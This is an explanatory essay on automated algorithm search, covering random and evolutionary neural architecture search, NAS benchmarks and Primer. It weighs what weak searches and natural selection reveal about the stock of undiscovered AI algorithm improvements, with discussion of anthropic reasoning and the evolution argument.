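# What weak automated searches reveal about undiscovered AI algorithms

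## How automated search for algorithms works, and why its yield is hard to interpret

Automated search for AI algorithms uses computers to look for better ways to build and train neural networks. A program proposes a change, tests it, and keeps it if it helps. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice back to at least the late 1980s. It drew wide attention only in 2017, after two researchers ran 800 graphics processors for two weeks to design networks automatically. The field is called AutoML, short for automated machine learning, and the part that deals with network designs is called neural architecture search.

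The gains have mostly been modest. White and colleagues say automated designs have overtaken the best human ones on many tasks, but the margins were often small. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, acknowledge "serious scepticism of outsiders" about their own field. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls the hype around AutoML during his doctorate and says it "never translated into changing my job".

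People draw two opposite conclusions from a record like this. One is that few good algorithms remain to be found because the easy ones were found first, a tendency economists call "fishing out". *A path to human autonomy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this argument and disputes it. According to the argument, scientists spent seven years trying to improve on the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and found only incremental gains (about 1,000-fold in total, by the essay's estimate), so a millionfold gain in the next five years looks unlikely. The essay responds that past rates predict future ones only while the research effort stays similar, and that capable AI systems would change the effort. Both the argument and the response concern human researchers, but the same reasoning applies to automated searches.

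A low yield could also mean that the search methods were weak. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, set a language-model agent to improve the training code of a small model, and critics objected that he had rediscovered AutoML. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports his reply that the older architecture search was "such a weak version of this that it's in its own category". His agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments, whereas AutoML systems tend to rely on random variation. If Karpathy is right, AutoML's results are poor evidence of what a better search method would find.

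The disagreement involves two quantities, the stock and the yield. The *stock* is the set of improvements to AI algorithms that nobody has found yet, measured by their number or by how much computation they would save. The *yield* is what a given search finds for a given amount of effort. Researchers can observe only the yield, but forecasts of automated AI researchers, meaning AI systems that choose, run and interpret AI experiments with little human help, depend on the stock.

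### What counts as an algorithm, and how a search scores one

A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights. Training means running the network on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them. Three parts of this process count as algorithms here. The architecture is the set of operations the network performs, their order, and how they connect. The optimizer is the rule that uses the measured error to set how far and in which direction each weight moves. A learning rule is broader than an optimizer and can also cover what the network learns from, such as the target its predictions should approach.

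In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) represented each candidate learning algorithm as one short program with three functions. Setup puts starting values into memory, Predict takes an example and produces a guess, and Learn uses the right answer to change the memory. To score a candidate, the computer runs Setup once, then alternates Predict and Learn over a set of training examples. It then runs Predict alone on examples kept out of training. The average error on those examples is the score for one task, and the median across several tasks is the candidate's overall score. Architecture searches follow the same pattern, except that people supply everything but the network's layout.

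A candidate algorithm's score means little unless it is compared with that of a baseline, the existing method it must beat. People have usually already spent years improving the baseline. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures software improvements by how much training compute (the amount of arithmetic) they save at the same level of capability. A method with a speedup of two reaches the baseline's result with half the compute.

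### One cycle of random search and one of evolution

Before a search starts, its designers fix a search space, the set of candidates the search can express. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used a space in which people had already fixed the overall structure of an image classifier. The search could change only two small modules, which repeat throughout the network. Each module has five steps, and each step takes two earlier signals, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the results. White and colleagues put the number of distinct networks in this space at 10^35. The space is still narrow in one respect, because every network in it is a stack of similar modules made from operations that people had already invented.

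Random search in such a space repeatedly draws a network at random, trains it, measures its accuracy on held-out images, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. Earlier results don't affect later draws. White and colleagues note that k trials will on average find a network in the top 100/k percent of the space, so 1,000 trials reach roughly the top 0.1%. How much better those networks are than the average depends on the space, so Lindauer and Hutter recommend a second comparison, random sampling, which takes a single random network without testing alternatives. If that network already does well, its performance is due to the design of the space and the training procedure.

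Evolutionary search adds selection. The version that Real and Aggarwal's team introduced, regularized evolution, starts from a population of 100 random networks, all trained and scored. One cycle then runs as follows:

1. The program draws 25 networks at random from the population. This is the tournament.
2. The most accurate of the 25 becomes the parent.
3. The program copies the parent and makes one random change, a mutation. It either reroutes one input within a module or swaps one operation for another from the list. (About one time in twenty it changes nothing.)
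4. It trains the resulting child, scores it and adds it to the population.
5. It removes the oldest network in the population, however good that network is.

The cycle repeated until the program had tested 20,000 networks, which took 450 graphics processors about a week. Training 20,000 full-sized networks would have taken far more computation, so the team used a proxy task, a small training run that stands in for the full-sized one. Each candidate was a small network trained for only 25 passes over a set of tiny labelled pictures. Afterwards the team enlarged the best 20 designs from each search and trained them for 600 passes.

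Removing the oldest network can discard a good one, and earlier methods commonly removed the worst of the sample instead. Real and colleagues conjectured that removing the oldest helps because training is noisy. A mediocre design sometimes scores well by luck, and if only bad scores lead to removal, a lucky network can stay for the whole run and fill the population with its descendants. When every network is soon removed, a design persists only if its copies keep scoring well each time they are retrained. Removing the oldest also worked better on a toy problem they built in which noise was the only difficulty.

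Evolution has been described as "random search plus selection". If the tournament shrinks from 25 networks to one, the selection disappears and a type of random search is left. Both are *weak searchers*, processes that propose candidates by chance or by small random changes, with no understanding of why they might work. Selection concentrates trials near designs that have already done well. That helps with improvements one or two mutations away, but much less with an idea that needs six changes at once, none of them useful alone. A *searcher with insight* is a person or AI system that uses an understanding of the problem to choose what to try, and that can add new kinds of candidate to the search space.

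### From the yield back to the stock

Elementary probability gives the link between what a search finds and what was there to find. Take every undiscovered idea inside the search space. Let p be the chance that a single trial hits a particular idea, n the number of trials, and d the chance that the test recognises the idea as good and that its gain survives at full scale. Then

expected finds = sum over all ideas of [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × d

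One trial misses the idea with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one hits it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying by d excludes ideas that the search hits but the test rejects, and ideas that pass the test but fail in a large model. The formula assumes that trials are independent, which is exactly true for random search. In evolutionary search, p changes as the population changes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

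Very different stocks can give the same result. The figures below are invented for illustration, with d set to 1 so that the test is perfect. They assume 23,000 trials, close to the number in the image-classifier run.

| | Small stock | Large stock |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered ideas | 10 | 900 |
| Chance that one trial hits a given idea | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Chance of hitting it in 23,000 trials | about 90% | about 1% |
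| Expected finds | about 9 | about 9 |
| Ideas left over | about 1 | about 891 |

Someone who sees only the nine finds cannot tell which column applies, but it matters for the next search. Suppose the next searcher has insight that makes them a hundred times more likely to hit any given idea, and also gets 23,000 trials. They should find around 560 more ideas if the stock is large, but there is only about one left to find if it is small.

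With enough trials, the weak searcher would uncover the large stock too, because every idea in the table has some chance of turning up. All of them lie within its *reach*, the part of the stock that a given searcher could find with unlimited trials. An idea that the search space cannot express has a p of zero, so no number of trials will find it.

### Four causes of a low yield

The simplest explanation for a low yield is an *exhausted field*, one where few worthwhile improvements remain for any searcher to find. What people have found by hand gives this some support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the innovations it tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale, and that together they saved less than a factor of ten in compute. On Epoch AI's reading of the same work, most of the progress it measured came from two changes: the move from an older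 design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. If ideas differ that much in value, the number a search finds is a poor measure of how much there is to find, since a search can find nine minor ideas and miss one worth more than all of them together.

A weak searcher lowers p by an amount that depends on how rare good candidates are in the search space. In the space of whole programs that the AutoML-Zero team searched, as few as one in 10^12 candidates can be good enough for even a trivial task. At the team's top speed of 10,000 candidates a second, a single processor core sampling at random would take about three years on average to find one.

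A narrow search space excludes good ideas altogether. White and colleagues explain that a small space of hand-picked choices makes a good network easier to find, while a large space built from primitive parts takes longer to search but leaves room for something truly new. The popular spaces lean heavily towards hand-picked choices. In one of them, which has 10^18 architectures, the networks differ rather little in performance, and White and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why sophisticated methods gain only marginally over the average random draw. Even an excellent search method would not gain much in that space. Li and Talwalkar (2019) report in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that random search can match a leading method, but this result may reflect the space as much as the method.

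Finally, the test may be poor or the baseline already strong. Small proxy tasks are a particular worry because some ideas help more in large models. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM when trained with 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many operations. A proxy task at the smaller size would have shown that the Transformer was better but greatly understated its advantage, and it could miss an idea that only helps at larger sizes. Gains on a proxy task also sometimes fade in the full-sized model.

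Ideas that people propose run into the same difficulty. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) asked why practitioners had adopted so few of the many proposed changes to the Transformer. They considered two explanations: the original might have been "near-perfect", which would mean few improvements were left to find, or the changes might help only in the code and tasks their inventors had used. When they rebuilt a wide range of these changes in one codebase, most made no meaningful difference, and several of those that did help had originated in that codebase. The Universal Transformer, which had a reputation for beating the original, did clearly worse (an error measure of 2.40 against 2.18). The researchers had deliberately used the same settings for every variant, and conceded that this might be too strict.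 An idea can lose such a comparison because it is bad or because nobody has tuned the settings to suit it.

Tuning also accounts for much of a baseline's strength. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) concluded that how people train a network matters more than which architecture they pick. Lindauer and Hutter report that in one common search space, better training techniques and larger networks together added 3% to test accuracy, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1%. Only the smaller gain is available to a search that varies just the architecture and uses a training procedure people have already refined. Training is also noisy, so a real gain of a few tenths of a percent can easily be mistaken for luck.

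## Natural selection as a blind search that produced human intelligence

Natural selection is a weak search, but random mutation and differences in reproduction were enough to produce the human brain. Some writers on AI have long taken this as grounds for optimism. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. He inferred that good designs can't be too rare, because a blind search found one. The pessimistic reading of AutoML leads to the opposite conclusion.

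### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set the inference out as four premises and a conclusion, and call it the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then engineers will not find it extremely difficult to build human-level machine intelligence.
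4. If engineers do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

They take this to mean that searching the possible algorithms for one that gives human-level intelligence on practical hardware is not too difficult. The difficulty depends largely on whether a series of small improvements can lead to the good designs.

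Premise 1 is well established, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 compares engineers with evolution, so it needs some reason from outside the argument to think that engineers are good at finding new solutions. But if we assume that engineers can solve problems far beyond evolution's reach, the argument becomes pointless, because they would succeed whatever evolution had done.

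Even if every premise holds, the argument would show only that a blind search can find at least one design for general intelligence. It would leave open how many better optimizers or architectures remain undiscovered and how much compute they would save.

### Why every observer finds that evolution succeeded

Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is to premise 2, which infers from a single success that success was likely. They describe two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, small improvements lead to them, and most planets with life produce human-level minds. In "Hard Intelligence", workable algorithms are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces such minds. In both scenarios, every civilization that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced it, because observers exist only where the search succeeded.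 This is called an observation selection effect.

Shulman compares the evolution of sonar and intelligence in the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it in bats and dolphins is good evidence that it is fairly easy. Nobody could have found themselves on a planet without intelligence, so the same reasoning doesn't show that intelligence is easy to evolve.

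The strength of the objection depends on how one should reason about which observer one is, a question philosophers dispute. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading answers with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. If you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

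Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all the people God created. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, while after tails only one person in a hundred is. Being in one of those rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, which gives heads a probability of 100/101. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so it starts with a 100 to 1 advantage. Your room number cancels that advantage, making heads and tails equally likely.

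If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, self-sampling makes human existence equally expected whether or not intelligence is hard to evolve, so our existence provides no support for premise 2. Self-indication favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, because about 10^1000 times as many planets would hold observers like us. Someone who accepts self-indication should stay confident that intelligence is not hard to evolve even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite conclusion by a trillion trillion to one.

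Many people see that as a reason to distrust the rule. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes an alternative that multiplies the probability that a particular observer exists by the probability of selecting that observer from everyone who exists. A more populous universe raises the first probability and lowers the second, so the preference for large populations disappears. Under this approach, as under self-sampling, the fact that humans evolved gives little support by itself to premise 2.

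### Evidence that survives the selection effect

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but not that it evolved in others. Shulman and Bostrom therefore give weight to convergent evolution, in which lineages develop similar abilities independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use, and crows and elephants also evolved impressive intelligence in their own lineages. If these abilities required extraordinary luck, we would not expect them to have evolved several times on one planet.

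Newer work strengthens the case that birds evolved intelligence separately from mammals. *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports on studies that compared brain cells in birds, reptiles and mammals, including how the cells develop in the embryo. The circuits that support complex cognition in birds and mammals look much alike in adults, but they form in different regions, at different times and from different types of neuron. The researchers concluded that the two groups probably evolved these circuits separately after their common ancestor, which lived 320 million years ago. However, mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that guides the development of these regions, so the separation is incomplete.

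This shared inheritance limits what we can infer from convergence. All these animals started with neurons, which evolved only once, so that step or an earlier one could have been extraordinarily lucky. Crow or octopus brains may also use algorithms that can't be extended to human level, much as a chess program can't be extended to other tasks. No other species has reached human level, but Shulman and Bostrom count that as only weak evidence that doing so is difficult, since the first species to get there may occupy the niche and prevent a second.

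The physicist Brandon Carter drew another kind of evidence from timing. Intelligence appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly half of the Sun's expected 10-billion-year lifetime, though the two periods have no obvious connection. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, it should have appeared when the Earth was younger. Carter inferred that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, and that it evolved in time on Earth by luck.

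The economist Robin Hanson used an example to show what such luck would look like. People each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. If some of the locks normally take far more than an hour, the successful people spend about the same time on each of those hard locks, whether it normally takes ten hours or a million years. The time left at the end is also about as long as the gap between opening one hard lock and the next.

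By more recent estimates, Earth will stay habitable for only about 1.1 billion more years, but that is still long enough to suggest that its past included few "hard steps". Hanson calculated that if there were seven, only 21% of the Earth-like planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. The model therefore rules out hundreds of such steps and implies, with high confidence, that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under self-sampling the evidence is mixed and may moderately support premise 2.

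Both halves of the timing argument rest on Carter's model, which geobiologists have since challenged. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. Complex cells, animals and humans may each have been unable to evolve until the planet's surface became habitable for them. If so, geology explains the long delay, and the delay is weak evidence of how rare good designs are. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved Carter's model.

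Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, where they identify the genetic code and symbolic language as the main obstacles. In each case, a code is useless without something to interpret it, the interpreter depends on the code, and both have to become stable together. Natural selection is poorly suited to such problems because the parts bring little benefit alone. If language was such an obstacle, then one hard step came near the end of the path to human intelligence, where convergent evolution gives no evidence that the step was easy. But it need not be hard for engineers, who already have language and can design a code and its interpreter together.

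### What further intelligence cost natural selection

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses natural selection to examine how much cognitive ability a given amount of further optimization adds. If the possible improvements were running out, each gain should take much more optimization than the last. He argues that human ancestry doesn't show this pattern, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brain sizes, tools and other remains suggest steady or slightly accelerating improvement.

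He also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, the leading species would have slowed down and competing species would have caught up, so chimpanzees might by now have a simple language. Poison seems closer to this pattern, since a great many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest.

One objection is that selection on brains may have intensified, so that later gains took more optimization even though they took no more time. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did intensify, but he thinks the mathematics of selection limits how much this supports the objection. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has roughly a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations if it does. With a 3% advantage and a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. If each improvement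 had brought much less benefit than the one before, most would have disappeared by chance and the rest would have spread too slowly to matter.

The argument's weak point is that natural selection rewards reproduction, not intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if everyone preferred the cleverest available mate, a slight cognitive gain could bring a large reproductive advantage, so returns to intelligence itself might have been falling all along. The fossil measures are also crude. His argument gives some reason to doubt that intelligence gets steeply harder to improve just below the human level, but it can't show how AI research will progress after people have spent decades collecting the easy gains. In an earlier essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he called this line of thought "mere analogic reasoning".

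### Does insight search much better than evolution?

Premise 3 requires engineers to be reasonably good at searching compared with evolution, and Yudkowsky thinks they are far better. He holds that a problem is no harder for engineers than for natural selection. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times, because a half-finished wheel is rarely useful and natural selection has no foresight. An engineer can imagine the whole design and correct it before building anything.

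*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a post on LessWrong, disputes the size of this advantage. It grants that intelligence can plan ahead, experiment directly and cross gaps that evolution can't, but argues that discoveries nobody knew to look for come from "dumb luck" in both cases. Its evidence that evolution is not far behind includes altruism, which benefits the group at a cost to the individual, and flight. Aircraft still can't match the energy efficiency and manoeuvrability of birds and insects, and a harpy eagle can carry off more than three-quarters of its own weight.

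Commenters replied that the comparison with eagles is unfair because small things are stronger for their weight than large ones, regardless of how they were designed. Others mentioned cars, trains and the Saturn V rocket, which have no counterpart in nature. A more basic problem is that the comparison measures the quality of the finished product, while the dispute is about how much searching each product took. Selection took millions of years to produce birds, while engineers reached supersonic flight within decades of the first aeroplane.

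The claim about luck is harder to dismiss. One commenter answered that discoveries increase with the number and ability of scientists and the time they have, which would be odd if discoveries were random. Another objected that some universities now employ more scientists than they did at any time in the 19th century, without producing ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations, and concluded, as in the fishing-out argument, that "the low hanging fruit gets picked quickly". Insight clearly helps where people understand the problem well enough to rule out most candidates. It might do little better than chance at finding ideas that no existing theory suggests, and the post is right that nobody knows what share of undiscovered ideas are of this kind.

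### The number of trials

Natural selection also made far more attempts than any laboratory has. Yudkowsky cites a rough estimate that it went through between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms before arriving at humans. The evolutionary search for image classifiers described in the previous section tested 20,000 networks, at least 10^25 times fewer. Even at 10,000 candidates a second per core, the top speed of the search over whole programs, a million processor cores would need about 3 trillion years to test 10^30 candidates. Each organism was also tested over an entire life in the real world, whereas the laboratory searches used short training runs on small networks.

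Raw counts exaggerate the gap, since most of those organisms were microbes and much of the selection was for traits such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimated the computation needed to simulate nervous systems alone. They assumed 10^25 neurons alive at any time and a billion years of evolution, simulated within one year. Depending on the simulation's level of detail, this would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. Better search methods might reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but Shulman and Bostrom saw no good way to tell which.

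The selection effect makes these figures even less certain. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* points out that evolution may have run on many planets and rarely produced intelligence, in which case the computation done on Earth understates the difficulty. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists one estimate that correcting for this could raise a total of 10^41 operations to as much as 10^47. The correction would be far larger under Hard Intelligence.

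A weak searcher's success is therefore stronger evidence than its failure. A success shows that blind trials can reach a good design, and a searcher with insight should usually need fewer trials. That conclusion is less certain for evolution, because we don't know on how many planets the same search failed. Twenty thousand failed trials are evidence only against designs common enough to turn up in about that many. Natural selection took roughly a billion years after life began to produce a complex cell, and its record up to then would have been a poor guide to what it could still find.

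## Neural architecture search: small gains in spaces with little to find

Researchers have trained every design in one small set of image classifiers, so they can list the designs that a search missed, which nobody can do for natural selection. *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) defines this set as a search space of about 423,000 networks and reports the measured accuracy of each. Anyone can use its table to check how many of the better designs in the space a given search finds.

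### A search space that researchers trained in full

Every network in the space is a stack of nine copies of one small module, called a cell. A cell has up to five steps between its input and output, and each step is one of three operations. Two are convolutions, which slide a small filter over the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. The third, max-pooling, keeps the largest value in each small patch. Ying and colleagues kept the cells small enough that they could train every network in the space, but large enough to include cells like those in ResNet and Inception, two successful networks designed by people. They trained each network three times at each of four training lengths. The roughly 5 million runs took more than 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

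The task was to classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories. The best network classified 94.32% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 93.12% for the ResNet-like cell and 92.95% for the Inception-like one. It cut the ResNet-like cell's error from 6.88% to 5.68%, or by about a sixth, which was the largest improvement any search of this space could have found.

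The top designs are rare. Eleven other networks came so close to the best that training noise could explain the difference, and a random draw picks one of these twelve about once in 50,000 tries. By the formula given earlier, 2,000 draws would include at least one about 4% of the time.

A search that misses all twelve loses surprisingly little accuracy. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used the finished table to simulate hundreds of searches. Its random searches tried 2,000 networks each, and the winners averaged 93.66% accuracy on the test pictures. A realistic ceiling is 94.18%, slightly below the best network's 94.32%, because a search has to pick its winner using a separate set of validation pictures. Even with validation scores for the whole space, it would usually pick a network that isn't quite the best on the test.

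| How the network was chosen | Average test accuracy | Share of the achievable gain over the ResNet-like cell |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-like cell, designed by people | 93.12% | none |
| Random search, 2,000 networks | 93.66% | about half |
| Regularized evolution, 2,000 networks | 93.97% | about four-fifths |
| Best validation score in the whole space | 94.18% | all |

Wen and colleagues call the gap between random search and the ceiling large, and it is large relative to what this space contains. Evolution clearly beats random search here. Ying and colleagues found that it reached random search's final result about five times faster, partly because similar networks tend to have similar accuracy. About 35% of the space lies within six small changes of a top design.

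Wen and colleagues' own method did better still. It trained 172 random networks, used the results to fit a small model that predicted the accuracy of untested designs, and then trained only the most promising ones. It needed about 220 networks to match what evolution achieved with 5,000, and after about 1,000 it came close to the best accuracy possible in the space. But it gained only about half a percentage point over random search, because the space contained hardly anything better.

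Much larger gains were already available outside this search space, so nearly exhausting it did not mean the field had little left to find. A comparison by Li and Talwalkar lists PyramidNet, a network designed by people, with an error of 2.31%, less than half that of the best network in Ying and colleagues' table. Ying and colleagues explain that their space left out more complex designs, and that they neither enlarged their networks nor used the newest training techniques. Someone who knew only their table might have concluded that image classifiers' errors could be cut by a sixth at most, when people had already cut them by more than half.

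### Comparisons with random designs

Nobody can train every network in the larger spaces, so researchers compared searches with random selection. Many of them used the space of 10^18 networks mentioned earlier, known as the DARTS space after a method called differentiable architecture search. The method builds one large network that contains every option and gives each option an adjustable weight. It tunes these weights much as training tunes a network, then keeps the options with the highest weights.

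Earlier papers had compared their methods with very few random networks, and one paper used only a single network. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a budget similar to DARTS's. To reduce the compute each trial needed, they used weight sharing, in which all the candidates use a common set of trained weights, so each can be scored roughly without training from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the network that random search chose had an average error of 2.85%. The published figure for DARTS was 2.76%, and Li and Talwalkar got 2.78% when they ran it themselves. Over six runs, random search averaged 2.92%, so DARTS was still slightly better.

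On a language benchmark, whether random search beat DARTS depended on chance. Random search reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another, while DARTS reached 55.9. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers proposing new search methods supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, which makes differences of a tenth of a percent hard to trust.

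*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* compared eight search methods on five image datasets against an even weaker baseline, the average random network with no search. For each combination of method and dataset, the researchers trained eight networks chosen by the method and eight random ones from the same space, all in the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the chosen networks did worse on average than the random ones. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, though one method improved on the random average by nearly 3% on a harder dataset.

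The same researchers then fully trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. All of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10, with an average of 97.03%. Other choices mattered more or nearly as much:

- Going from the simplest training procedure to the most advanced added more than three percentage points.
- Retraining the same network with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, and by up to 0.39.
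- Replacing the usual operations with a deliberately poor set lowered the average by only 0.18 points.

In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, Biderman and Scheirer (2020) concluded from results like these that architecture search "by and large does not work", and that a method that can't beat random networks isn't optimizing anything.

Some of the search methods were poor, as the 13 losses to chance show, but the evidence points more to the spaces as the main problem. If weak search were the main problem, the spaces would have to contain good designs that a better method could find. In the space where Ying and colleagues trained every network, the best one scored only half a point higher than what random search found. In the DARTS space, even bad operations did little harm, which suggests that the layout people had fixed beforehand accounted for most of the performance. Random search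 also does badly in large, diverse spaces, according to work that White and colleagues cite, so its success in the popular spaces partly reflects how many good networks the designers had included.

This evidence has two limits. A sample of 214 networks can't rule out outstanding designs that turn up once in a million draws, and a space of 10^18 networks could contain many of them. CIFAR-10 had also become so easy that it couldn't separate good designs from very good ones. Accuracy ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%, but the best of the 214 networks made about a third fewer errors than the worst.

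### What the convolutional spaces left out

While these searches were rearranging convolutions, people found a different way to classify images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Its main operation is self-attention, in which each patch takes in information from all the others, using weights the network computes from their content. After training on large amounts of data, the Vision Transformer did very well against the best convolutional networks and took substantially less compute to train.

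Networks in the DARTS space are stacks of convolutional cells, so a search of it "could never make the leap to vision transformers" (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026, *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*). Woehrle and colleagues argue that such narrow spaces are why architecture search didn't discover self-attention before people did.

That explanation is plausible, but the tests could also have been an obstacle. The Vision Transformer's advantage appeared after training on very large datasets, whereas the searches usually scored candidates on short training runs with tens of thousands of small images, so a search might have rejected the design even if its space had included it.

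The Vision Transformer applied self-attention, which was already standard in language models, to image recognition, where convolutions dominated. A search program confined to a fixed list of operations can't borrow an idea from another field in this way.

Search designers later added the new operation to their lists. *Automated Deep Learning* (2021), a review of the field, describes a gradual shift towards search spaces based on the Transformer. It also concludes that architecture search "simply shunts manual design into other processes", because people still have to decide what the space contains.

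More recent search spaces are much wider. *Universal Neural Architecture Space* (Týbl, 2025) combines convolutional networks, Transformers and hybrids in one space, and reports designs that beat the best hand-made networks under identical training. Woehrle and colleagues go further and build language models from elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication.

This freedom can produce networks that score well by copying the answers, a problem that narrower spaces avoid. A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, but during training the whole text passes through the network at once. A random combination of operations can easily let later tokens influence earlier predictions. Woehrle and colleagues solved this by having the space's rules track which values contain information from later tokens. The rules then hide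 those values or exclude operations that would leak them.

Evolution started from random designs and found networks in this space that could compete with a Transformer on small tasks. The language models used for comparison had only 10 to 20 million weights, so these results don't show whether the new designs would compete at the sizes that matter commercially.

### Gains in efficiency

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 understates what some of the older searches achieved. The evolutionary search from the first section, which tested 20,000 image classifiers, produced a family of networks called AmoebaNet. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison, one AmoebaNet has an average error of 2.55% with 2.8 million weights. Shake-Shake, a network designed by people, has almost the same error (2.56%) but about nine times as many weights (26.2 million). Differences in training may account for part of AmoebaNet's advantage.

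Small, fast networks are useful on phones, where memory and time are limited. White and colleagues list such settings among the successes of architecture search, along with ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark. Wen and colleagues also tested their method in a space of phone-sized networks, looking for accurate ones that would run in about 84 milliseconds, and it did clearly better than random search. Automated search suits this problem well because finding a good compromise between speed and accuracy means balancing many small choices.

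A search space can be simple. White and colleagues say the one behind EfficientNet, a 2019 family of image classifiers, varies only a network's depth, its width and the resolution of its input images. They add that adjusting such settings while the operations stay fixed could equally be called tuning. Such a search can make a known design more efficient but can't discover a new one.

### Primer: a search that started from the Transformer

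The best evidence that a weak searcher can find something valuable comes from language models. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched for a version of the Transformer that needs less compute to train. The search space consisted of programs made from simple functions such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Self-attention was not one of these functions, but a program could build it from them.

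Of the random programs in this space that were as long as the Transformer's, 78% broke down within five minutes of training. For this reason, So and colleagues filled the starting population with copies of the Transformer and let regularized evolution mutate them. Every candidate had the same training budget and was scored on how well it predicted text at the end. A change that slowed each training step could still improve the score if the model learned enough extra per step to make up for it. The search stopped weak candidates early, so a trial took about 1.1 chip-hours on average. With about 25,000 candidates, the whole search took the equivalent of roughly three years on a single chip.

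Two simple changes account for most of the improvement. The Transformer's ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and Primer squares the result. Primer also modifies self-attention by adding a small convolution that blends each token's values with those of the two tokens before it.

In the headline result, Primer matched T5, a well-known Transformer from Google, with 4.2 times less training compute at about 500 million weights. But people had already improved on the original T5 design. When So's team built a stronger baseline with three of those improvements, Primer matched that with half the training compute.

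Most of the saving behind the larger number came from changes that people had already found. The original T5 design used about 15,700 chip-hours. To reach the same quality, the strengthened baseline needed 4,600 and Primer needed 3,800, so the baseline needed only about a fifth more compute than Primer. Primer's lead grew with longer training. It reached the strengthened baseline's final quality in 8,300 chip-hours instead of 16,500. So and colleagues warn that training the baseline for longer than necessary can inflate such ratios, and they copied T5's published training settings to avoid this.

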